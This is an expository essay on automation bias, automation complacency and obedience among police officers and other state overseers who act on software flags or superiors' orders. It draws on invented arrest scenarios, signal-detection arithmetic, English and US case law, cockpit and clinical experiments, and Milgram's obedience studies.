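# Overseers Who Do Not Question Orders: Automation Bias and Obedience in Policing and State Force

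## An overseer, a directive and four reasons for not questioning it

Police officers, soldiers and civil servants make arrests, launch strikes and impose penalties on the basis of another person's orders or a machine's output. They are often the last people who could stop a mistaken or unlawful action, and research on obedience and automation bias bears on why they may let it through. Obedience means doing what an authority demands because the authority demands it, whatever one's own judgement. The best-known studies of it are Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which ordinary people followed an experimenter's instructions to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. Automation bias, which researchers began studying in cockpits and control rooms, means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. Both can influence officers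 in a modern police station, where an instruction to arrest someone may start as software output and reach the arresting officer through a sergeant.

An overseer is a person with the authority to stop or change an action that a machine or a superior has directed. A directive is an order from a superior, or a machine output that tells someone what to do or whom to act against. This sense of "overseer" is wider than some. In the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, an "operator" has proper training and enough authority to override the system. A constable with no training on the software can still leave a man alone, so he is an overseer too. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, with people explicitly assigned to monitor a system and to intervene when it creates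 a risk. A patrol officer may have no such assignment and hold the power to intervene all the same. (The word also has an ugly history in the United States, where overseers ran the work of slaves on plantations. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, avoid it because of its connotation there and write "oversight person".)

Decision support software recommends, scores or flags, but leaves the formal decision to a person. One example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017. It sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and officers still decided on custody.

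People who write about such systems classify human overseers by how close they are to each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a human in the loop as someone who approves every decision, a human on the loop as someone who watches the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop as someone who sets objectives and reviews overall results. An officer who must rule on each flag before anyone makes an arrest is in the loop, but the term does not specify how the officer decides. The EDPS argues that if the officer accepts a flag mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Gaube and colleagues add that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

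### Three questions for the overseer

An overseer who receives a directive has to settle whether the claim behind it is true, whether the act it orders is lawful, and whether they may refuse.

The claim is usually a plain matter of fact, such as that this man is the burglar or that truck carries weapons. Lawfulness depends on what the rules allow someone to do about that fact. The overseer's freedom to refuse varies a good deal with their position. In English law, a constable who arrests on reasonable suspicion is in a strong position to refuse, because the decision to arrest belongs to the constable and not to the superior who asked for it. An American trial judge took nearly the opposite view of an officer whose patrol-car computer showed a warrant, saying the officer would have been derelict in his duty if he had not made the arrest. Soldiers generally have less freedom to refuse than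 constables, since their duty to refuse covers only orders that would be obviously illegal to a person of ordinary sense.

### Four officers and one wrongful arrest

Suppose that face-matching software at an English police station compares a still image of a burglar with stored photographs and flags a man at a local address. The image shows a tattoo across the back of the burglar's left hand, but the man who opens the door has no tattoo. In four versions of this case, a different constable goes to the door, and each one arrests him.

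The first constable shows automation bias. He sees the bare hand but believes the flag, reasoning that the software has compared thousands of faces while he has compared one, and that the mark in the still is probably a shadow.

The second overseer never opened the still image. The last two hundred flags had been correct, and at some point she stopped looking. This is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. If a friend asked her whether the software makes mistakes, she would say that of course it does.

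The third thinks this is probably the wrong man and radios the station to say so. His sergeant tells him to bring the man in, and he does, because he thinks the decision is the sergeant's.

The fourth has the same doubt, knows that the decision is hers, and would walk away if doing so had no consequences for her. But her station requires officers to justify in writing every flag they reject, and requires no justification for an arrest. She also remembers how a colleague's career suffered last year after he let go a flagged man who turned out to be guilty.

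The custody record looks the same in all four cases, but a single fix would fail in most of them. The officer who believed the flag needs better information about flags. The EDPS recommends that training include real cases of system failure, and points to research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. It might also help to have him describe the person in the still before the software gives him a name, because, as Sterz and colleagues note, people anchor on an output they see first and pay more attention to whatever agrees with it.

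None of this would do much for the officer who had stopped checking. She knows that the software fails but has no reason to look hard at flag number 201. X-ray screening addresses this problem with threat image projection, which inserts realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and gives the screener instant feedback on whether she caught them. A police force could plant fake flags in the same way, provided that someone called the officer back before she reached the door.

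Showing the obedient officer accuracy figures would only confirm what he already suspects. He needs to hear from someone whose authority he accepts that the decision is his own, and he needs a way to raise objections with someone other than the sergeant. A second reviewer is a common recommendation, but it helps him only if that reviewer did not give the order.

The force has to change the consequences of refusing for the officer who feared them. The EDPS says operators may let an output stand because they fear what will happen to them if the system later proves right, and that they can exercise agency only where overriding carries no explicit or implicit penalty. Its example comes from Polish employment offices between 2014 and 2019, where advisers had formal authority to override a profiling algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. Removing the penalties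 would distinguish the fearful officer from the obedient one, because only the fearful officer would start refusing.

Sterz and colleagues offer a general checklist that sorts these cases fairly well, though not perfectly. They say a person oversees a system effectively only with causal power (an available action would make a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose an action and follow through) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). The officer who believed the flag and the officer who never looked both lack epistemic access, for different reasons. The obedient and fearful officers are harder to place. Both know enough, and both could leave the man on his doorstep. Refusing may be unattractive, but Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as real, unlike a pseudo-option such as a stop button that does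 not work. Both officers therefore seem to lack fitting intentions. If so, the checklist groups them together, although protection from reprisals would help only the fearful one.

The motives of real officers are also less distinct than those of invented ones. An officer who fears the consequences of refusing has a strong incentive to persuade herself that the flag is right, and after a year she may sincerely believe it. Researchers cannot separate the motives using arrest records alone, so much of the evidence on each has to come from experiments.

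### Hits, misses and the unlucky officer

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's work as signal detection, a framework that psychologists use for any task in which a person must pick out a signal from noise. The signal here is a wrong directive. An overseer who stops a wrong directive scores a hit. One who lets it through has a miss. One who stops a directive that was right has raised a false alarm. (Software has false alarms of its own. When it flags an innocent man and the officer arrests him, the software's false alarm has become the officer's miss.)

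The two kinds of error trade off against each other. Take a station that receives 1,000 flags a year, of which 50 are wrong; the numbers are invented. An officer who acts on all of them is right 950 times and has 50 misses and no hits. An officer who rejects all of them has 50 hits and 950 false alarms. A third who checks each flag with some care might catch 40 of the 50 and wrongly reject 95 of the 950. Whether her checking is worth it depends on what the errors cost:

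total cost = (cost of a miss × number of misses) + (cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms)

Checking removes 40 misses and adds 95 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same calculation with measured rates, but its overseers were language models, so the rates are no guide to police officers. A more detailed record of how the work had been done cut the overseers' misses from 1.4% to zero but raised their false alarms from 39% to 60%, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

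The formula adds the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm as if both fell on the same person. In policing, a miss harms the man wrongly jailed, while the officer is likely to hear about a false alarm if the suspect she released commits another burglary. That difference alone would make a self-interested officer more inclined to act on the flag.

A fifth constable gets a version of the case in which the burglar wore gloves, so there is no tattoo to notice. He compares the still with the man at the door and finds a strong likeness. The records desk confirms the address and an old conviction for burglary. When the constable asks where he was that night, the man says he was at home alone. The constable arrests him, but the burglar was the man's cousin, who looks just like him.

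This counts as a miss, but it is hard to see what the constable should have done differently. Under English law, reasonable suspicion can rest on information that later proves wrong. An arrest is also not unlawful merely because investigators had not completed enquiries that would have cleared the suspect, according to the case note on *Salmon v Northern Ireland Chief Constable* (2013) from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. An officer who never checks the flags will have no misses in a month when every flag happens to be right, but she is still not doing her job. Counting bad outcomes is therefore a poor measure of scrutiny.

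A real case resembles the fifth constable's. In January 1991 Bryan Sargent, a Phoenix police officer, stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street outside the police station. The patrol car's computer showed a warrant for Evans's arrest, and Sargent arrested him. A judge had quashed the warrant 17 days earlier, and the court's file contained no record that anyone had told the sheriff's office. Arizona conceded that the arrest was unconstitutional. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the US Supreme Court nevertheless found no indication that Sargent had acted unreasonably in relying on the computer record.

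Justice O'Connor, who agreed with the result, limited that excuse. She wrote that police could not reasonably rely on a records system that had no mechanism to keep it accurate and that routinely led to false arrests, and that they may not rely on such technology "blindly". The strength of Sargent's excuse therefore depends on how often the records were wrong, and there was little evidence about that. The court's chief clerk estimated that such errors happened once every three or four years. She also testified that when her staff searched the files after this one, they found three more.

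### Why legality is harder to check than fact

The computer had correctly identified Evans, but Sargent's arrest of him was still unlawful. A correct match doesn't establish that an arrest is lawful, because a match score measures how alike two images are, which has no bearing on whether a power of arrest exists.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Mohamed Raissi* (2008) shows the point more clearly. Ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Detective Constable Bredo arrested Mohamed Raissi in London on suspicion of terrorism. The police held him for four and a half days and released him without charge. The FBI had linked Raissi's brother Lotfi to the attacks, and Bredo knew that the brothers were close, lived fairly near each other and had access to each other's homes. The court accepted all of this but held that it did not amount to reasonable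 grounds for suspecting Mohamed. Bredo also knew that senior officers suspected Mohamed, and he trusted that they had good reasons which they had not passed on. Although he evidently acted in good faith, this was no defence, because an officer must have the grounds in his own mind. Bredo is more like the constable who believed the flag than the one who obeyed against his own judgement, except that he trusted colleagues rather than software.

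Checking a fact means comparing a claim with the world, such as by looking at the hand or ringing the records desk. Checking an arrest in English law means establishing that the officer actually suspects the person, that a reasonable person with the same information would too, and that making the arrest is a rational use of the officer's discretion. The obedient constable may fail the first test if he has come to doubt so much that he no longer suspects the man. Even when the police have the right suspect, the law may also require that the arrest be necessary. *B,N,O,Q,R,U,V v Chief Constable of N.I* (2015), a judgment published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, splits necessity into two tests: whether the police actually believed that they needed to make the arrest, and whether they had reasonable grounds for deciding so.

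Small differences in a statute's wording can also change whether an officer may rely on an order alone. One anti-terrorism statute for Northern Ireland let a constable arrest anyone "whom he suspects". In 1984 the House of Lords held that a superior's instruction could supply that suspicion, and that the constable might not be entitled to question it. A later statute required "reasonable grounds" for the suspicion, and in *O'Hara*, decided in 1996, the same court held that a bare instruction did not meet this requirement. *Officer had reasonable grounds for arrest of suspect* (Magrath, 1996) explains that the constable needs some basis for the suspicion, such as an informer's report. O'Hara himself lost because the trial judge inferred that the officer's briefing had contained more than the order. Neither case settles whether an unexplained computer flag is more like an informer's report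 or a bare order.

Experience also does little to help an officer learn from mistakes of law. A factual error tends to surface quickly, for example when the suspect produces an alibi. But the Court of Appeal did not settle whether Raissi's arrest was lawful until November 2008, more than seven years after the arrest. The trial judge found that another officer's arrest of Lotfi's wife in the same operation was lawful, though he called the evidence for it scanty.

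## Automation bias and complacency

The constable who trusted the flag over the bare hand showed automation bias, because he had the evidence in front of him and weighed it badly. His colleague showed automation complacency by never opening the still image. Researchers disagree about whether bias and complacency are separate. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, uses the two terms interchangeably for simplicity. The distinction still matters, because someone who is good at weighing evidence may fail to look at it.

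Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong machine output, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer who has stopped checking the software's output can make both, by arresting an innocent man it flagged and by walking past a wanted man it missed.

People can also err in the other direction. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. What people say about a machine is a poor guide to which of these faults they have. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and others, which Romeo and Conti describe, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as worse when it came from an AI system, and relied on it anyway. (Selective adherence, which is following machine advice when it fits what one already believes, can look like bias or aversion depending on which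 cases a researcher counts.)

It can be reasonable to follow a machine that turns out to be wrong. Romeo and Conti describe appropriate reliance as relying on automation only when its information is accurate. That is a fair ideal, but it doesn't help an officer on a doorstep who doesn't yet know whether the information is accurate. Her reliance is reasonable if it fits what she knows about the software's record and about the suspect. The same difficulty affects the research, because the most common measure of automation bias in the 35 experiments was agreement with incorrect recommendations, and people sometimes have good reasons to agree with those.

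### When an officer should defer

Take an aid that is right in 95% of cases and an officer who is right in 80%; the figures are invented. For every suspect, each gives a verdict of "arrest" or "don't arrest". Assume that half of the suspects are guilty and half are innocent (equal priors), and that the aid and the officer are each as accurate with the guilty as with the innocent. Assume also that their errors are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. In 1,000 cases:

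| Who favours arrest | Guilty suspects | Innocent suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 380 | 5 |
| Only the aid | 95 | 20 |
| Only the officer | 20 | 95 |
| Neither | 5 | 380 |

The officer and the aid disagree in 230 of the 1,000 cases, or 23% (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80), and the aid is right in 190 of those, about 83%. If a false arrest and a missed one are equally bad, and the officer knows nothing about the case beyond these averages, she should defer to the aid whenever they disagree. She will then be right 95% of the time instead of 80%, but she will catch none of the aid's 50 errors, so her review will not make the decisions any more accurate than the aid alone. She will also get the worst possible score on a test that counts agreement with wrong recommendations, even though deferring is her most accurate option.

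The answer changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If the officer refuses to arrest in all 115 cases where only the aid favours it, she spares 20 innocent people and lets 95 guilty ones go. That is worthwhile if a false arrest is more than 4.75 times (95/20) as bad as a missed one. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. He was writing about punishment, which is graver than arrest, but a ratio of 4.75 is still plausible. An officer who arrests only when she and the aid agree makes 5 false arrests instead of 25 and misses 120 guilty people instead of 25. Her overall accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%, so a manager who tracks only accuracy will conclude that she is doing harm.

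Both assumptions matter a good deal. If one person in a hundred in the scanned crowd is wanted, a flag that the officer doubts is right only about 5% of the time. She should then refuse unless missing a wanted person is about twenty times worse than arresting an innocent one. The independence assumption fails more easily. An officer and an aid that work from the same dark image will tend to misjudge the same faces, and if she erred in every case where the aid erred, she would never do better by refusing. Seeing the aid's answer first also makes her judgment less independent. In a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti include, people assessed whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw the AI assessment before forming their own view were more likely to go along with it when it was wrong.

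This arithmetic does not excuse the constable with the flagged man. His 80% is an average over all his cases, most of which contain no evidence as clear as a missing tattoo. Once he has seen the man's bare hand, the relevant comparison is between the flag and that evidence.

### Following an aid against better evidence

An experiment can distinguish automation bias from sensible deference only if it includes cases in which following the machine is plainly the wrong choice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated flight that included such cases. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment.

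Eighty undergraduates each completed eight short flights on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Everyone in the group remembered that the gauges were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

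Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Those without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong directive, participants followed it 3.92 times out of six, or 65%, although the correct answer was on the same screen. One person resisted all six, and 23% resisted none. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but her own mean works out at 59%. The 65% looks like the commission rate in the wrong place.)

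Participants underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events and gave correct directives about 82% of the time, when the true figure for each was 94%. A police force that asks its officers whether they trust its software could therefore be reassured by sceptical answers from officers who still follow it against the evidence. Participants who agreed in a questionnaire afterwards that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints had made more errors of both kinds, as had those who thought it made them more accurate. The correlations ran from 0.44 to 0.66, but with only 39 people and answers given after the event, they don't establish a cause.

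Whether the aid did harm overall is less clear than the experiment's reputation suggests. Skitka reports that over all 100 events, the aided group gave 88.67 correct responses and the unaided group 83.68. Yet the 1999 abstract reports that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took that gap as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly, about two fewer on the events it failed to announce and, if the totals are right, about four fewer on the events where its directive was wrong, for a net gain of five if every event matters equally. A police force would want to know which responses it was losing, because acting on a wrong directive could mean arresting an innocent man.

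In a further experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, Skitka found that having a partner had no effect on either kind of error. This casts doubt on the idea that two officers would correct each other's reliance on a flag.

### How people stop checking

Skitka's participants made errors within a single session, but complacency takes some time to develop. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tracked it in 40 people over four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. They had to notice and fix any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes,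 participants with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the routine's failures than those with variable reliability.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe what seems to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the automated routine caught 14 when set to high reliability and nine when set to low. After the fourth block, the group whose routine varied in reliability detected more than 80% of the malfunctions the routine missed, while the detection rate stayed low in the group whose routine was constant. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

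Surprisingly, the routine's level of reliability made no difference to how well people monitored it. People whose routine missed seven of every 16 malfunctions did no better than people whose routine missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected constant reliability to matter, on the theory that people form a view of a device early and stop revising it. If so, an officer could become complacent about fairly poor software, as long as it was consistently poor.

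The experimenters told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automated, but also told them to supervise the automation. Some of the neglect was therefore obedience to the first instruction rather than complacency. The groups had the same instructions, so this cannot explain the gap between them, but it may explain why the constant group did so badly. Officers receive similar mixed messages if a force buys software to save them time and then asks them to check everything it produces.

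When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability had no effect. When they had other work, they probably missed failures because it drew their attention away. If they had simply believed in the routine, they should have missed its failures when monitoring was the only task too. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) builds a general model around this idea and argues that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same attentional process.

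Their model begins with a person's tendency to treat a particular system inattentively, which they call complacency potential. It depends on how reliable the system is, how steady that reliability is and how much of the job the system does, as well as on the person, including their attitude to technology. Whether the tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation. An officer with one flag to review may check it carefully however much she likes the software. With a radio going and a queue of calls, she looks at the underlying image less often, or looks at it without taking it in, and so understands less about the case.

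As long as the software's flags are right, the officer can leave them unchecked without causing trouble. Each time she does, she learns that checking is unnecessary, and her complacency potential rises. This is the model's first feedback loop. When the software eventually fails, her inattention leads to an omission error if the software raised no alarm, or a commission error if it flagged the wrong man. If she notices the failure, a second loop lowers her trust and makes her more attentive. Failures are rare, so the first loop runs far more often. In policing, the second may hardly run at all, because the arresting officer has often gone off shift by the time someone releases the suspect.

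The model fits the gauge experiments well, and it explains why people who say that a system is fallible still stop checking it. It does less to explain the constable at the door, who saw the hand but discounted it. Romeo and Conti attribute part of automation bias to decisions rather than attention, since people also follow advice to save mental effort or because it confirms what they already think. The model also gives no quantities, so a force cannot use it to estimate how many correct flags it takes for an officer to stop looking.

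### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Better software gives a police force fewer incorrect flags, but it also makes officers more likely to fail to catch each one that remains, for reasons that have little to do with laziness.

If the aid in the earlier example is 99% accurate instead of 95%, it makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 50. When it and the officer disagree, the aid is right about 96% of the time instead of 83%, so the officer's chance of being right falls from about one in six to one in 25. Even a perfectly rational officer then has less reason to act on her doubts, including the correct ones. Rejecting every flag that only the aid supports is now justified only if a false arrest is at least about 25 times as bad as a missed one.

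Checking also yields less when errors are rarer. Suppose a careful check takes five minutes and always catches an error. With 1,000 flags and 50 errors, an officer spends 100 minutes for every wrong flag she finds. With five errors she spends nearly 17 hours, and she may go months without finding one. If her sergeant asks what the checking has achieved, she will have little to show him. It may still be worth doing, because 17 hours is not much to spend on keeping an innocent person out of a cell, but she won't learn that from her own experience.

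She also gets less practice at recognising wrong flags and fewer reminders that they exist. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2017 review Romeo and Conti draw on, concluded that higher accuracy can strengthen trust and so make automation bias more likely. The 1992 experiment gives this only limited support, because participants monitored equally poorly whether the automation's constant reliability was high or low. But even the more reliable routine missed one malfunction in eight, and Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that the problem could persist at 99% reliability or higher.

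More accurate software can still be better for the public even if officers stop catching its errors. If the old software makes 50 errors and officers catch 80% of them, 10 get through. If the new software makes only five, fewer get through even if officers catch none. But it is dangerous to assume that officers will still catch 80% of the errors with the new software, and that only one wrongful arrest will result.

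### Clinicians, language models and police officers

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. They pooled a small group of comparable studies and estimated that erroneous advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This is a relative increase, so if clinicians without an aid got 20% of cases wrong, erroneous advice would raise that to about 25%.

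More recent experiments have produced much larger figures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% with a correct suggestion to 19.8% with a wrong one, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops are not comparable with Goddard's 26%, because they combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Skitka's study is a cleaner measure of how an aid affects people because it had an unaided control group.

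Romeo and Conti bring the evidence up to April 2025. The 35 experiments they cover had 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them from a single study of people classifying aircraft. They offer no new pooled estimate, and the experiments are probably too varied for one to mean much, but they add detail about who over-relies and when. Professional experience is the most consistent protection, though it doesn't remove the effect. Confidence alone does not protect people, and neither does emphasising their responsibility. The aircraft study, by Horowitz and Kahn, found that people with the least knowledge of AI tended to reject its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable came closest to relying on it by the right amount. If that holds for police, a short introductory course could move officers from rejecting AI advice to relying on it too much.

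Their review also qualifies the attentional account, because it found over-reliance even when people had only one task, if checking the machine's answer was difficult enough. Parasuraman's participants may have monitored a few gauges so well when they had nothing else to do because the task was easy. An officer comparing two grainy faces has a harder task, and more time may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

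Nearly all of this research concerns aids that produce an alert, a score or a category. A language model can also give an officer a paragraph of reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured wording makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. The trial is good evidence that the bias extends to language models. To find out whether language models make the bias worse, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer as prose and as a bare label.

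Language models may also be harder to judge from experience. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading general-purpose systems as "jagged", meaning that the systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. An officer who has watched a model summarise a complicated fraud file correctly will naturally expect it to get a date of birth right. Findings in Romeo and Conti's review suggest that she would be slow to correct that expectation. People who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. People also tended to carry trust over from one AI system to the next, which they rarely do with human colleagues.

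The student experiments are a weak basis for predicting how often police officers will make these errors. Skitka's participants took part for course credit, trained for only minutes, and could not send anyone to jail by pressing the wrong button. They also had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge, whereas an officer can often call the records desk. But the machines in these experiments failed far more often than a police force would presumably tolerate, and participants could see the failures. Officers with more reliable software would have less reason to stay alert. Higher stakes may also sharpen their attention less than one would hope. In an experiment by Sato and colleagues with 40 people, those in the high-risk condition trusted an imperfect warning system more, although simulated risk is a poor substitute for real risk.

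Clinicians are closer to police because they are professionals who make consequential decisions, and the mammogram results show that people with long experience of a task can still rely far too much on a machine's advice. But a radiologist is experienced in reading the same images the machine advises on. A patrol officer with 20 years of service may have had no training in comparing faces, so the inexperienced mammogram readers could be the better comparison for that task.

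Only one of the 35 experiments used police officers. Selten and colleagues (2023) gave 124 officers written scenarios involving burglaries, cash-machine robberies and stabbings, along with recommendations from an algorithm. They found no evidence of automation bias, and the officers mostly accepted recommendations that matched their own judgement. Romeo and Conti object that a finding like this leaves out people who express reluctance about a machine's advice and then follow it, as the radiologists did. The result is still the most direct evidence from these experiments, and it is a reason for caution about applying the 65% commission rate found among students in a flight simulator to police officers. It is less informative about an officer who has only an algorithm's flag and a blurred photograph, and has not formed her own judgement.

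## Obedience to people and to machines

The constable who radioed his doubts to the station did not believe the flag, but he arrested the man because his sergeant told him to. Much of what psychologists know about this kind of compliance comes from experiments Stanley Milgram ran between August 1961 and May 1962, mostly at Yale University.

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) described the first version. Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven, among them postal clerks, engineers and labourers, for what he called a study of memory. Each man met an accountant trained to pose as another volunteer. A rigged draw made the recruit the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and sat the teacher at a panel of 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and had to shock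 him for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The shocks were fake, though each teacher first received a real one of 45 volts as a sample. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.

If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four set phrases, or prods, which he used in order. The first was a polite request to continue, and the last was that the teacher had no other choice. A teacher who still refused after the fourth could stop. Twenty-six of the 40 went on to the last switch, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen psychology students had predicted, on average, that about one person in a hundred would reach the end. Many of the teachers sweated, trembled and stuttered, and three had fits of laughter that they could not control. (Some accounts give 25 of 40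 instead of 26. Milgram, in *The Perils of Obedience*, uses that figure for a version in which the teacher could hear the learner cry out.)

### What raised and lowered obedience

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, tabulated the results of all 23 versions that Milgram ran. These are the ones that bear most on enforcement, along with the first version and one in which nobody gave orders about the voltage:

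| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, learner pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Experimenter goes away and leaves a telephone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Another teacher presses the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

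The last row makes it hard to argue that the teachers simply enjoyed hurting someone. Milgram reports that when they could choose the shock level, their average was below 60 volts.

In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell by about two-thirds when the experimenter gave orders by telephone instead of in person. Milgram's 1974 book also describes how some participants in this version gave weaker shocks than ordered while assuring the experimenter that they were following instructions. A police officer sent to a home can similarly evade an order by falsely radioing back that nobody answered.

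In the version with the highest rate of obedience, the teacher only read out the words while an actor worked the switches. Many people in a police force have a similar role. The analyst who runs a face search and the clerk who types up a warrant both help to jail a man without touching him, and they may find it easier to follow orders than the officer who handcuffs him does.

*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) describes a version of the obedience experiment in which two of the three teachers were actors. One actor refused to continue after 150 volts and the other after 210, and 36 of the 40 real participants then defied the experimenter. Afterwards, 27 of the 36 said that they would have stopped without the actors' example. Only 14 of 40 had stopped when there was no example, so many of the 27 were probably wrong about themselves. When the two actors obeyed instead, they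 made little difference, with 29 of 40 participants reaching the end compared with 26 of 40 without them. These results are compatible with Skitka's finding that partners did not reduce each other's reliance on an automated aid, because her partners were merely present and had no instructions to object.

In one version of Milgram's experiment, two experimenters gave opposite orders, one to stop and the other to continue, and 4 of 20 teachers went to the end. That count comes from the second part of the session, since the first part ended at 150 volts. Milgram's book reports that nobody reached the end, probably because it counts the first part. A constable is in a similar position to these teachers when a sergeant wants an arrest and a legal adviser doesn't.

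Each version had at most 40 participants, and Milgram often invented a new one to follow up a hunch, so comparisons between any two are unreliable. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 740 participants from 21 versions and found eight features that independently affected obedience. Obedience depended on how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, whether he was in the room, and whether peers rebelled. The other features concerned the teacher's relation to the learner, such as how close together they sat and whether they already knew each other. In one version, the learner said before the session began that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted. This condition was not among the eight features, and 16 of 40 teachers went to the end anyway. That is fewer than the 26 in the baseline version, and a bigger sample might have shown an effect, but the stated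 right to leave did not protect the learner very well.

### Rival explanations

Milgram's own explanation was the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes and so no longer feels fully responsible for what he does. His best illustration is a man he calls Fred Prozi, who was about fifty and out of work. At 180 volts Prozi protested that he was not going to kill the learner, and asked who would take responsibility if something happened. The experimenter said that he would, and Prozi carried on, complaining, to 450 volts. The obedient constable reasons in much the same way when he treats the arrest as his sergeant's decision.

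Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam offer an alternative to Milgram's explanation, called engaged followership. They argue that the teachers in his experiment identified with science and with the experimenter who represented it, and harmed the learner because they wanted to help a cause they thought worthwhile. On this account, the constable brings the man in because he shares his sergeant's goal of catching burglars. Milgram's theory implies that a force should keep reminding officers that they are responsible for their own arrests, while engaged followership implies that it should persuade them that letting the wrong man go is part of good policing.

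The agentic state fits three of the variations well. It should weaken when the authority leaves the room or contradicts himself, and a person who isn't pressing the switch has less responsibility to give up. It has trouble explaining the variation with the rebels, where the experimenter was as firm as ever and most people defied him. Milgram suggested that many of the original teachers had been close to refusing, and that the rebels' example led people like them to refuse. This seems reasonable, but it describes people who are still deciding what to do, whereas people in the agentic state have handed the decision to someone else.

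Engaged followership better explains the effect of the rebels, who gave the teacher another group to identify with, but it explains the effect of giving orders by telephone less well. Science is just as worthwhile when the scientist leaves the building, so the theory can explain that effect only if people identified with the experimenter as well as with his cause. Grzyb and Doliński (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, object that these are two different things and that Reicher and Haslam treat them as one. They also cite an experiment in which the shocks supposedly served a commercial marketing test. Obedience was as high as when participants thought the purpose was scientific.

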